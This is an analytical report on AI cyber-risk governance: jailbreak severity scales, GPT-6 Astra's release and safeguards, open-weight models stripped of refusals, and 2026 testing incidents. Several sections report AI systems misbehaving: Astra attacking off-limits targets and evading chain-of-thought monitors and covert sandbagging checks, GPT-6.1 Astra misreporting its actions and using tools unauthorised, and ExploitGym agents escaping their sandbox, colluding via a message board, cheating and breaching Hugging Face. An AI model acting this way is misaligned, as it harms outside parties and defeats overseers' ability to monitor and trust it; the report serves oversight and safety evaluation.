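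Anthropic developed the draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, for merely informative findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Raters score four factors and add the scores to get a level. They may then raise the level, for example if a bypass will take a long time to fix, but they may not lower it.

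| Factor | What earns a high score | How the Amazon bypass might score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gained | Speeds up even experts, beyond what existing tools offer | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | Works on many targets or kinds of attack | Probably above zero, since it exposed several flaws |
| Ease of use in an attack | Works within a try or two, with little skill | Possibly high, since Anthropic called the bypass relatively simple |
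| Ease of discovery | Already public, or easy to find | Unclear: Amazon reported it privately, but others might find a simple method |

A score of zero for capability gained ends the process at CJS-0, the lowest possible rating. If Anthropic's comparison is correct, the bypass that led to the suspension of two models would get that rating. If the gain was small but not zero, the other three factors would count and could raise the rating. Because the result depends heavily on Anthropic's own comparison, that is the part of the rating that most needs an outside check.

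The score for capability gained also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. SecurityBrief UK explains that a bypass that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have been a major gain for attackers, but the same behaviour would score zero today because ordinary scanners detect the flaw. This scoring is sensible for deciding which bypass to fix first, but it also means that ratings will fall as competitors release stronger models, even if attackers in general become more dangerous. The fixed baseline in Anthropic's CB-2 threshold avoids this effect.

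Any scale is useful only if people report what they find. Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber bypasses of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls the programme markedly more transparent than usual. Researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and they may tell other affected companies. But Anthropic doesn't pay them, and the programme doesn't cover bypasses related to biological or chemical weapons.

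In November, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, published version 1.0 of an industry-wide framework for grading AI jailbreaks. Kumari's *Explained* lists its four factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, which closely match those in Anthropic's draft. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, which security teams use to score ordinary software flaws. The Forum still planned to test the framework on different bypasses and invited comments until 21 December, so its ratings were not yet an established standard.

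A developer could not tell from a rating alone when the US government might step in again. After the June order, an official told Axios that any model at Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing such models by the start of August but was still keeping the standards confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

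## GPT-6 Astra: released after crossing the highest cyber threshold

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber ability in its policy, and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while vetted users can get wider permissions. Anthropic, by contrast, had withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April although none of its written thresholds required it to do so.

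### From first warning to release in 27 days

OpenAI first warned that Astra might be Critical on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, staff had concluded from a few days of internal tests and expert judgment that they could not rule this out. OpenAI had rated its previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, only High.

OpenAI introduced stricter protections without being certain they were needed, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and encryption of the model's parameters. It also began monitoring Astra whenever the model worked as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks, including during training and testing.

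In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded with a separate pause, stopping some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August after putting new security requirements in place. Some smaller experiments were still on hold when OpenAI announced the Critical finding.

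### The evidence that Astra was Critical

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the browser test on which Mythos 5 had captured 78% of the flags. The scores may not be comparable, because OpenAI pooled five attempts at each flaw. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that Astra may also have learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different published one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second set of 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and it found and used two unreported flaws.

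The strongest evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the machine, and told it to find a way to break into both. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the public release's protections. It adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. On the operating system, it took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's permissions into full control.

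Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, also found an improvement. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its defences in place. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, adds that neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category.

OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, or to new kinds of attack on hardened targets. The published evidence covers only one browser and one operating system, so it falls somewhat short of the first condition. OpenAI may have had other evidence that was unsafe to publish. Wrongly calling a model Critical leads to safeguards it doesn't need, which is much less dangerous than wrongly calling it High.

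### Which safeguards were off

OpenAI removed different safeguards for different tests. It charted Astra's exploit results using Daybreak Blue, a setting with wider permissions for vetted defenders, and it ran its tests of the model's conduct without cyber safeguards. It does not say which safeguards were off when its experts tested the browser and operating system. This omission matters little for the Critical finding, because refusals could only have made Astra look less capable.

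Refusals matter more when a low score is supposed to be reassuring. OpenAI rated Astra High in biology, not Critical. On one set of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% mark that OpenAI uses as a sign of High ability. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Without refusals, the score would be between the two. OpenAI also ran the biology tests for Critical ability on a helpful-only version, which scored below the marks for that level.

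Those low scores are evidence of low capability only if Astra was trying. To test whether it could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a quiz about dangerous knowledge without being caught. A second model read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and spotted fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. The experiment doesn't show that Astra sandbags without being told to, but it weakens any decision that depends on a low score, such as the finding that Astra was not Critical in biology.

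### The conditions OpenAI said it had met

Under OpenAI's policy, the safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company looked for protection both against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra doing harm nobody had requested. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided the safeguards were good enough for a public launch.

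To test the safeguards against misuse, OpenAI retried cyber bypasses from earlier tests and found that none produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. It also searched for new bypasses, found some that got help with exploits, and added protections against them. Four private companies also tried to break the safeguards. Unlike ordinary attackers, they could see which layer had blocked each attempt, but they found no bypass that met OpenAI's severity criteria. This is fairly strong evidence that the safeguards work. However, OpenAI doesn't say what result would have stopped the release, so outsiders can see that Astra is harder to bypass than its predecessor but can't tell whether it is hard enough.

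To test Astra's own conduct, OpenAI set hacking exercises that were extremely difficult or impossible and placed decoy targets in the systems running the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, attacked the decoys in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI also had both models continue 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor flagged serious misconduct in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Six days after launch, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that seeing no failures in such tests does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

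One reason for this caution is that Astra often recognises when it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting. Apollo had only three days with the model and did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence either way.

OpenAI intended monitoring to catch misbehaviour that training had not removed, but its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. OpenAI released it mainly because it had done well in the conduct tests. The company was therefore relying more heavily on those tests, while the model was also getting better at recognising them.

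### What the public gets and what Daybreak adds

OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its trusted-access programme for cyber defence. Paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Even the first organisations began with the full cyber safeguards. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and wider access was to come later through Daybreak Blue.

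The public version of Astra will do defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws but will not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. As with Fable 5, a fast classifier screens conversations and passes suspicious ones to a slower model. Astra also refuses many requests it would normally accept if they come from accounts OpenAI considers risky.

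In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks by default when asked to show that a flaw is exploitable, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences, the share rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Defenders need this kind of help to decide which flaws to repair first, but they will almost never get it from Astra outside the programme.

Daybreak Blue still has some safeguards. Even with the wider permissions, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests that go beyond the programme's purpose. Anthropic was less restrictive with Mythos 5, removing the relevant classifiers for trusted partners. OpenAI's approach is safer if someone steals a defender's account, but it will interfere with more legitimate work.

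Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can apply by verifying their identity. Each person must turn on extra account security to use Daybreak Blue. OpenAI is also restricting access for high-risk organisations and countries.

OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt ordinary users' harmless work, including long tasks unrelated to security. If the monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review it and continue. If a company's own software is running Astra through OpenAI's developer interface, the task stops.

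### Attacks that nobody requested

The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra and got a less reassuring result than OpenAI had. It gave the model simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The institute watched for supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's programs depend on, against targets that were outside the exercise and that nobody had asked Astra to attack. Other AI models simulated the responses to Astra's actions, so it could not harm any real system.

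At launch, OpenAI reported that Astra had behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It gave no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the result doesn't show whether Astra does this more or less often than its predecessor.

This score depends on conduct as well as ability. Astra had to be able to carry out such an attack and also attempt it, so an equally skilled model that stayed within the exercise would have scored zero.

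When the institute told Astra more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the attacks fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500. The instruction left Astra just as able to carry them out, so the drop reflects how willing it was to attempt them. Explicit instructions may therefore be an easy precaution, though users can't list every action they don't want.

Astra's conduct when the limits were vague is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding. In a sample of runs that were more likely to go wrong, its reasoning always addressed which targets the exercise covered, but Astra often attacked other targets. It frequently asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

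The best argument for discounting the result is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, sometimes because it had correctly spotted mistakes in the environment. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the test is much weaker evidence about how it would treat real ones. The institute could not yet tell whether Astra limits its attacks in this way. It pointed out that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking off-limits targets.

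Astra never attacked the decoys in OpenAI's test but attacked outside targets in the institute's, so the decoy result can't support a general claim about how well Astra behaves. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, nonetheless presents the model as the most aligned in the world. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises the announcement for leaving out the British findings, which appeared only in the system card. The criticism is fair, although Socket has an interest in the subject because it sells protection against supply-chain attacks.

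### Would misuse classifiers have stopped them?

Misuse classifiers could stop some of these attacks, because malicious code looks much the same whether or not the user wanted it. The institute's results can't show how many they would stop, because OpenAI doesn't say whether its cyber classifiers were on during the tests. OpenAI says the institute switched them off in its July tests of GPT-5.6 Sol to measure "underlying capability". The classifiers would help least in Daybreak Blue, where OpenAI deliberately allows more exploit work. Vetting users doesn't solve the problem either, because an honest security engineer could give Astra a legitimate task and find that it had attacked someone else.

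OpenAI has a separate monitor for this danger. It reads Astra's chain of thought and actions to check whether Astra is departing from the user's instructions, and it can pause or end a task. The monitor doesn't hold up each step, so Astra may do harm before the monitor reacts. For some requests from developers' software, it can send an alert but cannot pause the task automatically.

The monitor's access to actions is important because Astra can keep its reasoning uninformative. In one experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy and told it that a monitor was reading its chain of thought. Astra wrote less reasoning, and a monitor that saw only the reasoning missed some attacks, while one that also saw the actions caught them all. These attacks were blatant, however, and OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes disguise subtler sabotage as ordinary work.

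### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had failed to meet the company's safety standards. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model misrepresented its actions to users more often than earlier versions did. It also took actions and used outside tools without asking for authorisation. OpenAI plans to train the underlying model further for use in later versions.

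When GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability crossed OpenAI's highest threshold, the company responded with safeguards and limits on access. GPT-6.1 Astra's failures were in how it behaved, and OpenAI did not release it even to vetted users. This difference makes sense because limiting access can keep a dangerous ability away from criminals, but it doesn't protect trustworthy customers from a model that misreports its own work. OpenAI had already described monitoring as an extra layer and said there was no substitute for a well-behaved model.

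Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was also easier than withholding GPT-6 Astra would have been, because OpenAI still had a flagship to sell. On 29 September, as news of the cancellation spread, OpenAI added a new product called dots to the system card. Dots are always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Agents that work continuously have more opportunities to exceed their instructions, and exceeding instructions was one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market.

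OpenAI still assigns safeguards mainly by ability. On 22 September, it released the cheaper GPT-6 Sol, which it rated High, with the safeguards it had used for GPT-5.6. Those predate the monitor for unauthorised actions that it introduced with Astra. A weaker model can do less damage when it misbehaves, which is a reasonable argument for lighter safeguards, but GPT-6 Sol behaved worse than Astra in one test. When the models came across a message board with instructions to misbehave, GPT-6 Sol carried out the forbidden action in 11% of the runs in which it found the board, while Astra never did.

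## Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove

OpenAI could keep GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, and if someone finds a serious bypass of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, it can repair them or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these options. Users run their own copies, which nobody can recall, without the developer's classifiers, account checks or monitoring. The download includes the model's trained refusals, but users can remove them cheaply.

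For an open-weight model, a test without safeguards therefore comes close to measuring the capabilities the developer would be releasing. Most people will use the model unmodified, and companies that host it can add filters, but the developer has to allow for the least cautious user when deciding whether to release it. Hardware is not much of an obstacle either. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models runs on a single data-centre chip, and the smaller can run with 16 gigabytes of memory, about as much as an ordinary laptop has.

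Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High can go on general release if its safeguards are good enough. A determined user could remove nearly any safeguard from an open-weight model, so a High rating nearly rules out releasing a model's weights.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could train the model up to High ability in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would advance what open models could do. To find out, its researchers used the malicious fine-tuning described earlier and compared the result with human experts, three open-weight models from Chinese companies, and OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High.

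| Biology test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (strong individual expert); 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median) | Below |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (strong individual expert) | Below |

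Wallace and colleagues report that the retrained model did worse than o3 on all their own biology tests except the one on hands-on knowledge, where it scored one point higher. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it averaged about the same as o3. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field.

The extra training hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 puzzles, but on professional-level puzzles it scored three percentage points below o3, and no model broke into any of five simulated networks without hints. gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals could not raise the score. It failed mostly because it managed its time poorly and used tools clumsily. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker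 could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but on a live system the attempts would probably attract attention.

To judge whether gpt-oss would advance open models, OpenAI compared it with existing ones and found that on most biology tests, at least one already came close. The comparison was stricter on gpt-oss than on its rivals because OpenAI retrained only its own model, which makes the finding more convincing. But the finding also depended on timing, and the same model would have looked like a bigger step if OpenAI had released it a few weeks earlier. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1 as its main comparison, and Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing. OpenAI says these two had advanced far enough that gpt-oss no longer added much.

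The tests may also have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not try training the model on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI invited METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. OpenAI later explained that it did not ask them to repeat the experiment because the retraining took so many resources. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Partly as a result, it added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures and a new test based on unpublished procedures.

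METR (2025) describes how narrow the review was. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The threat that METR reviewed also left out some routes to harm, such as a biology company retraining the model for its own research and then publishing the new weights. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI approval over its published account. It says it changed none of its conclusions, but it removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

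METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published what would count as High. On METR's account, o3 had beaten the expert mark on three of four biology tests and missed it only on the test about errors in published procedures. That one test could therefore have decided whether a model counted as High. OpenAI first replied that it judged all the evidence together. It later said that it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, registered in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss did worse than o3 but not how far either was from High. This matters more for an open-weight model than a closed one, because OpenAI could not reverse the release if its judgment was wrong.

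### Larger models have more to hide

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how much danger refusals conceal in models of different sizes. They tested Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 families, which together ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, before and after removing the safeguards. They scored each model by multiplying its accuracy on harmless questions related to dangerous subjects by the share of openly dangerous requests it agreed to answer. They call the difference between the two scores the safety gap.

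On biology, accuracy rose from around 55% for the smallest Llama model to around 85% for the largest. Removing safeguards made little difference to accuracy but raised compliance from below 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%. Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives a score that, when compliance rises from 5% to 95%, goes from 0.04 to 0.81 for a model with 85% accuracy and from 0.03 to 0.52 for one with 55% accuracy. The gap between scores with and without safeguards therefore widens as accuracy rises, and the Qwen models showed the same pattern. With safeguards on, scores stayed roughly flat across sizes, so a developer who tested only those versions would have seen almost no change in danger as its models grew.

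Retraining the Llama models to remove their safeguards typically made their answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 points worse, though the drop was smaller for larger models. Another removal method left quality about the same.

The score is a rough guide to danger. A model that guessed at random on the four-option questions and complied with 95% of requests would still score 0.24. Dombrowski and colleagues also note that models may answer dangerous questions less accurately than the harmless ones used to measure accuracy, which would make the score too high. An AI model wrote the dangerous requests, and the researchers did not check whether the answers were correct.

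### Altered models in circulation

In May 2026, the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested altered versions of open models from Meta and Google. Financial Times journalists removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times report. The altered model stated the lethal dose of a poison, which the original would not discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about spreading a toxic gas indoors and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

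The maker of one program for removing safeguards told the newspaper that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. Nobody else appears to have confirmed these figures, and they don't show why people downloaded the models, since some people want a model without refusals for fiction or security work. The newspaper's tests show that the models will answer, but the newspaper doesn't say whether experts checked the answers or whether the same information was easy to find elsewhere.

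Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, ran a much larger test and published the results in October 2026. It put 627 requests that a terrorist might make to 162 models and ranked 134 of the models, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. Of these, 81 gave at least one complete answer and another 51 gave useful advice, The National reports. The other two, both from Anthropic, passed provisionally.

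CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that a model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100 for refusing consistently. With their safeguards in place, open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones. But all 13 altered models failed, and removing the safeguards from one small Llama model cut its score from 97 to about 3.

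These scores measure almost entirely whether a model will answer. A weak model that answers everything badly could score as low as a strong one that answers everything well, and Tech Against Terrorism says its benchmark does not measure whether a person could act on the answers. Apart from one chatbot, it found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models. A self-described Nazi had made that chatbot by giving a persona to a model with its safeguards removed, and had sold access to it.

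In September, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards, but there is little evidence that such models have caused harm. Developers have no record of misuse on private computers, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. It could also mean that most altered models are still too weak to add much to an attacker's own skill.

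### The argument from marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues make the best-known argument for judging open models by their marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argue that critics should show how much an open model adds to what someone could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools, after allowing for existing defences. Evidence that someone could misuse the model isn't enough on its own. They found that research at the time was insufficient to measure marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

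The argument works well against some of the evidence above, since a chatbot that states the lethal dose of a poison adds very little if the figure is in reference books. The argument also covers the benefits that would be lost under a ban. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists several. Users can keep their data private, adapt a model to a particular task and pay only for the computing power. The provider can't change or retire a model that they depend on. Researchers also need access to weights for some kinds of safety work, including the institute's own. OpenAI says open models could be especially useful for health care in places where privacy or cost rules out a commercial service.

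The choice of baseline can make the added risk look smaller than it is. On biology, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3, which it treated as an upper limit on what an attacker could get from the public version by bypassing its safeguards. If bypasses are difficult or monitoring catches them, attackers get much less than that from the public version. Other open-weight models are a fairer baseline, because users can remove their safeguards too.

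A more serious objection is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose every new open model scores three points higher than the previous best on a test of dangerous biology. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but after ten releases the best open model scores 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues, who relied partly on marginal risk to support releasing gpt-oss, warn about this problem. They recommend also considering absolute risk, so that a series of small increases doesn't bring open models to High or Critical ability.

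For one company considering one model, holding back may well be pointless if a competitor will release an equally capable model next month. This argument is much less persuasive when every developer makes it, since each is then relying on the others to release. Marginal risk is a sensible way to estimate the harm from a single release, but as the only rule it would never stop a gradual rise in the ability of released models. A fixed ceiling on ability would stop that rise, but only among developers that accept one.

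Meta's policy appears to include such a ceiling, at least in principle. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that Meta does not release models posing a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. It is hard to see which mitigations could suffice for a downloadable model if users can remove them in minutes. In a commentary on an earlier round of the Tech Against Terrorism tests, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point asks whether a model with dangerous abilities and no robust safeguards should be released at all.

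### How much time restricting closed models buys

If open models soon match closed ones, keeping a closed model from the public only delays wide access to its abilities. In July 2026, AISI estimated this delay for hacking. It compared open models with earlier closed models that had performed about as well on its tests, then counted the months between their release dates. The best open model at the time was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short hacking tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

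The estimate has a fairly wide margin of error. AISI gave the open models no special training or tools, so their true lag may be a little shorter. The longer figure comes from only a few simulated networks, and AISI treats it as weaker evidence. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, lagged by five months on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack, it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier. The results cover only hacking, so they don't show how long open models would take to match a closed one in biology.

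With a lag of four to seven months, an open model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, would arrive between early August and early November. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump.

Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release it as open weights by 27 July. In a joint assessment with the British institute, CAISI (2026) found that the model completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10 less than four months earlier. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

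Other results suggest a longer lag. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, it scored 32% and they averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. It never gained full control of what the target program ran, while they did so on about half of the 41 flaws. But GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, had scored only 34% in Anthropic's tests. If the two sets of tests are comparable, Kimi K3 was slightly behind an ordinary commercial model and far behind the restricted ones.

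A restriction therefore probably gives defenders months, and perhaps longer for the hardest tasks. They can use that time to repair flaws, but the owners of some equipment take years to install repairs.

Open models may also be cheaper to misuse. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A user could therefore make about 70 attempts with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, although extra attempts help only with tasks that the model can sometimes complete.

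### What Chinese developers publish

The strongest open models in these tests came from Chinese companies, so how those companies test their models before release matters a great deal. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed public documents in 2025 and found no reports that the Chinese developers they covered had tested models without safeguards. Alibaba's report on Qwen-2.5 had a short safety section on subjects such as crime and fraud, apparently based on the model with its safeguards in place. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1 or its other models. Both companies may have changed their practice since then, and they may have run unpublished tests. Meta said that it had assessed risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it published neither its methods nor its results.

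Outside testers have since supplied some of the missing evidence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation that found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the leading closed models in ability but far behind on safety. Government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack networks, and that DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only occasionally. For hacking, at least, testing these models as released gives nearly the same result as testing them without safeguards.

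CAISI published its assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights. Test results can still influence the decision to release if they are available before the weights are, but after that they can only help defenders prepare.

### Safeguards that might survive release

If a model never learns dangerous material, users who remove its refusals gain access to less of it. OpenAI tried a mild version of this with gpt-oss, filtering out hazardous biological documents and roughly halving the amount of data it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction in biology data. After removing both models' refusals, they found that the two did about equally well on biology tests, so the reduction had made no clear difference.

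That result is evidence against light filtering, but more thorough filtering may work better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) argues that filtering can build in protection that is hard to remove with later training. But a model that lacks a fact can still look it up. In OpenAI's tests, much of the improvement in biology came from letting the model browse the web. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because attackers need many of the same programming skills that ordinary customers pay for. Kawin Ethayarajh, who studies applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that a model without dangerous knowledge may also fail to notice when someone is using it for harm.

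Developers can also try to make a model's refusals harder to remove. Dombrowski and colleagues did not test models protected this way, but they cite later work that found the existing methods fairly brittle. In August 2026, researchers at the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI reported defeating the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested (University of Waterloo, *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’*, 2026).

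Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to test how hard each model's safeguards are to remove before they release it, and to publish the results. If a well-funded team spent months trying to restore a model's dangerous abilities and failed, the developer would have a much better case for releasing the weights. Until a model passes such a test, it is safest to assume that users can access all of its capabilities.

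## Access for testers and the test incidents of 2026

Giving a tester access to a model without safeguards is much more limited than publishing the model's weights. The model normally stays on the developer's computers, and the tester sends it requests over a connection that the developer can cut. A model too dangerous for general release may therefore still be safe enough to test this way, and testing is needed to find out how dangerous it is.

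Testing also carries risks. During tests of their hacking ability in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google attacked real organisations, although the testers did not want them to. The main worry with a released model is a malicious user, but a test without safeguards can also go wrong because of what the model does by itself.

### Five kinds of access

| Who has access | Number of users | Purpose | Isolation | Monitoring | Can the developer withdraw access? | Who can best prevent harm? |
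|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tester | A small team | Measuring ability or attacking safeguards | Usually possible | By tester, developer or both | Yes | Tester and developer |
| Developer's staff | From one team to most of the company | Research, coding and tests | Possible for tests, harder for daily work | By developer | Yes, but the weights can still be stolen | Developer |
| Trusted partner | Up to a few hundred organisations | Defence or research | Rarely practical | By developer, with few blocks | Yes | Partner, and developer through its choice of partners |
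| General release | Anyone who registers or pays | Any permitted use | None | Automated, with human review | Yes | Developer, through its safeguards |
| Open weights | Anyone | Anything | Only if the user wants it | None by developer | No | User, once the weights are out |

Trusted access is closer to a release than to a test. Partners in programmes such as Project Glasswing want to find flaws in software they use, so a sealed environment would defeat the purpose. Testers can usually work in one, using copies and invented targets.

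### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure, on 21 July, that it had reduced the models' refusals of cyber requests and left its usual classifiers off. The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service. On 8 July, they began using a previously unknown flaw in that service to get online.

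Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems while looking for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) blames much of the incident on tasks that may have been impossible. There were 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents were supposed to work separately but had improvised a message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the scoring would also check how they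 had found it.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, made some repairs and resumed its cyber tests two days later. The agents were back online the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the company's own dates strongly support that description.

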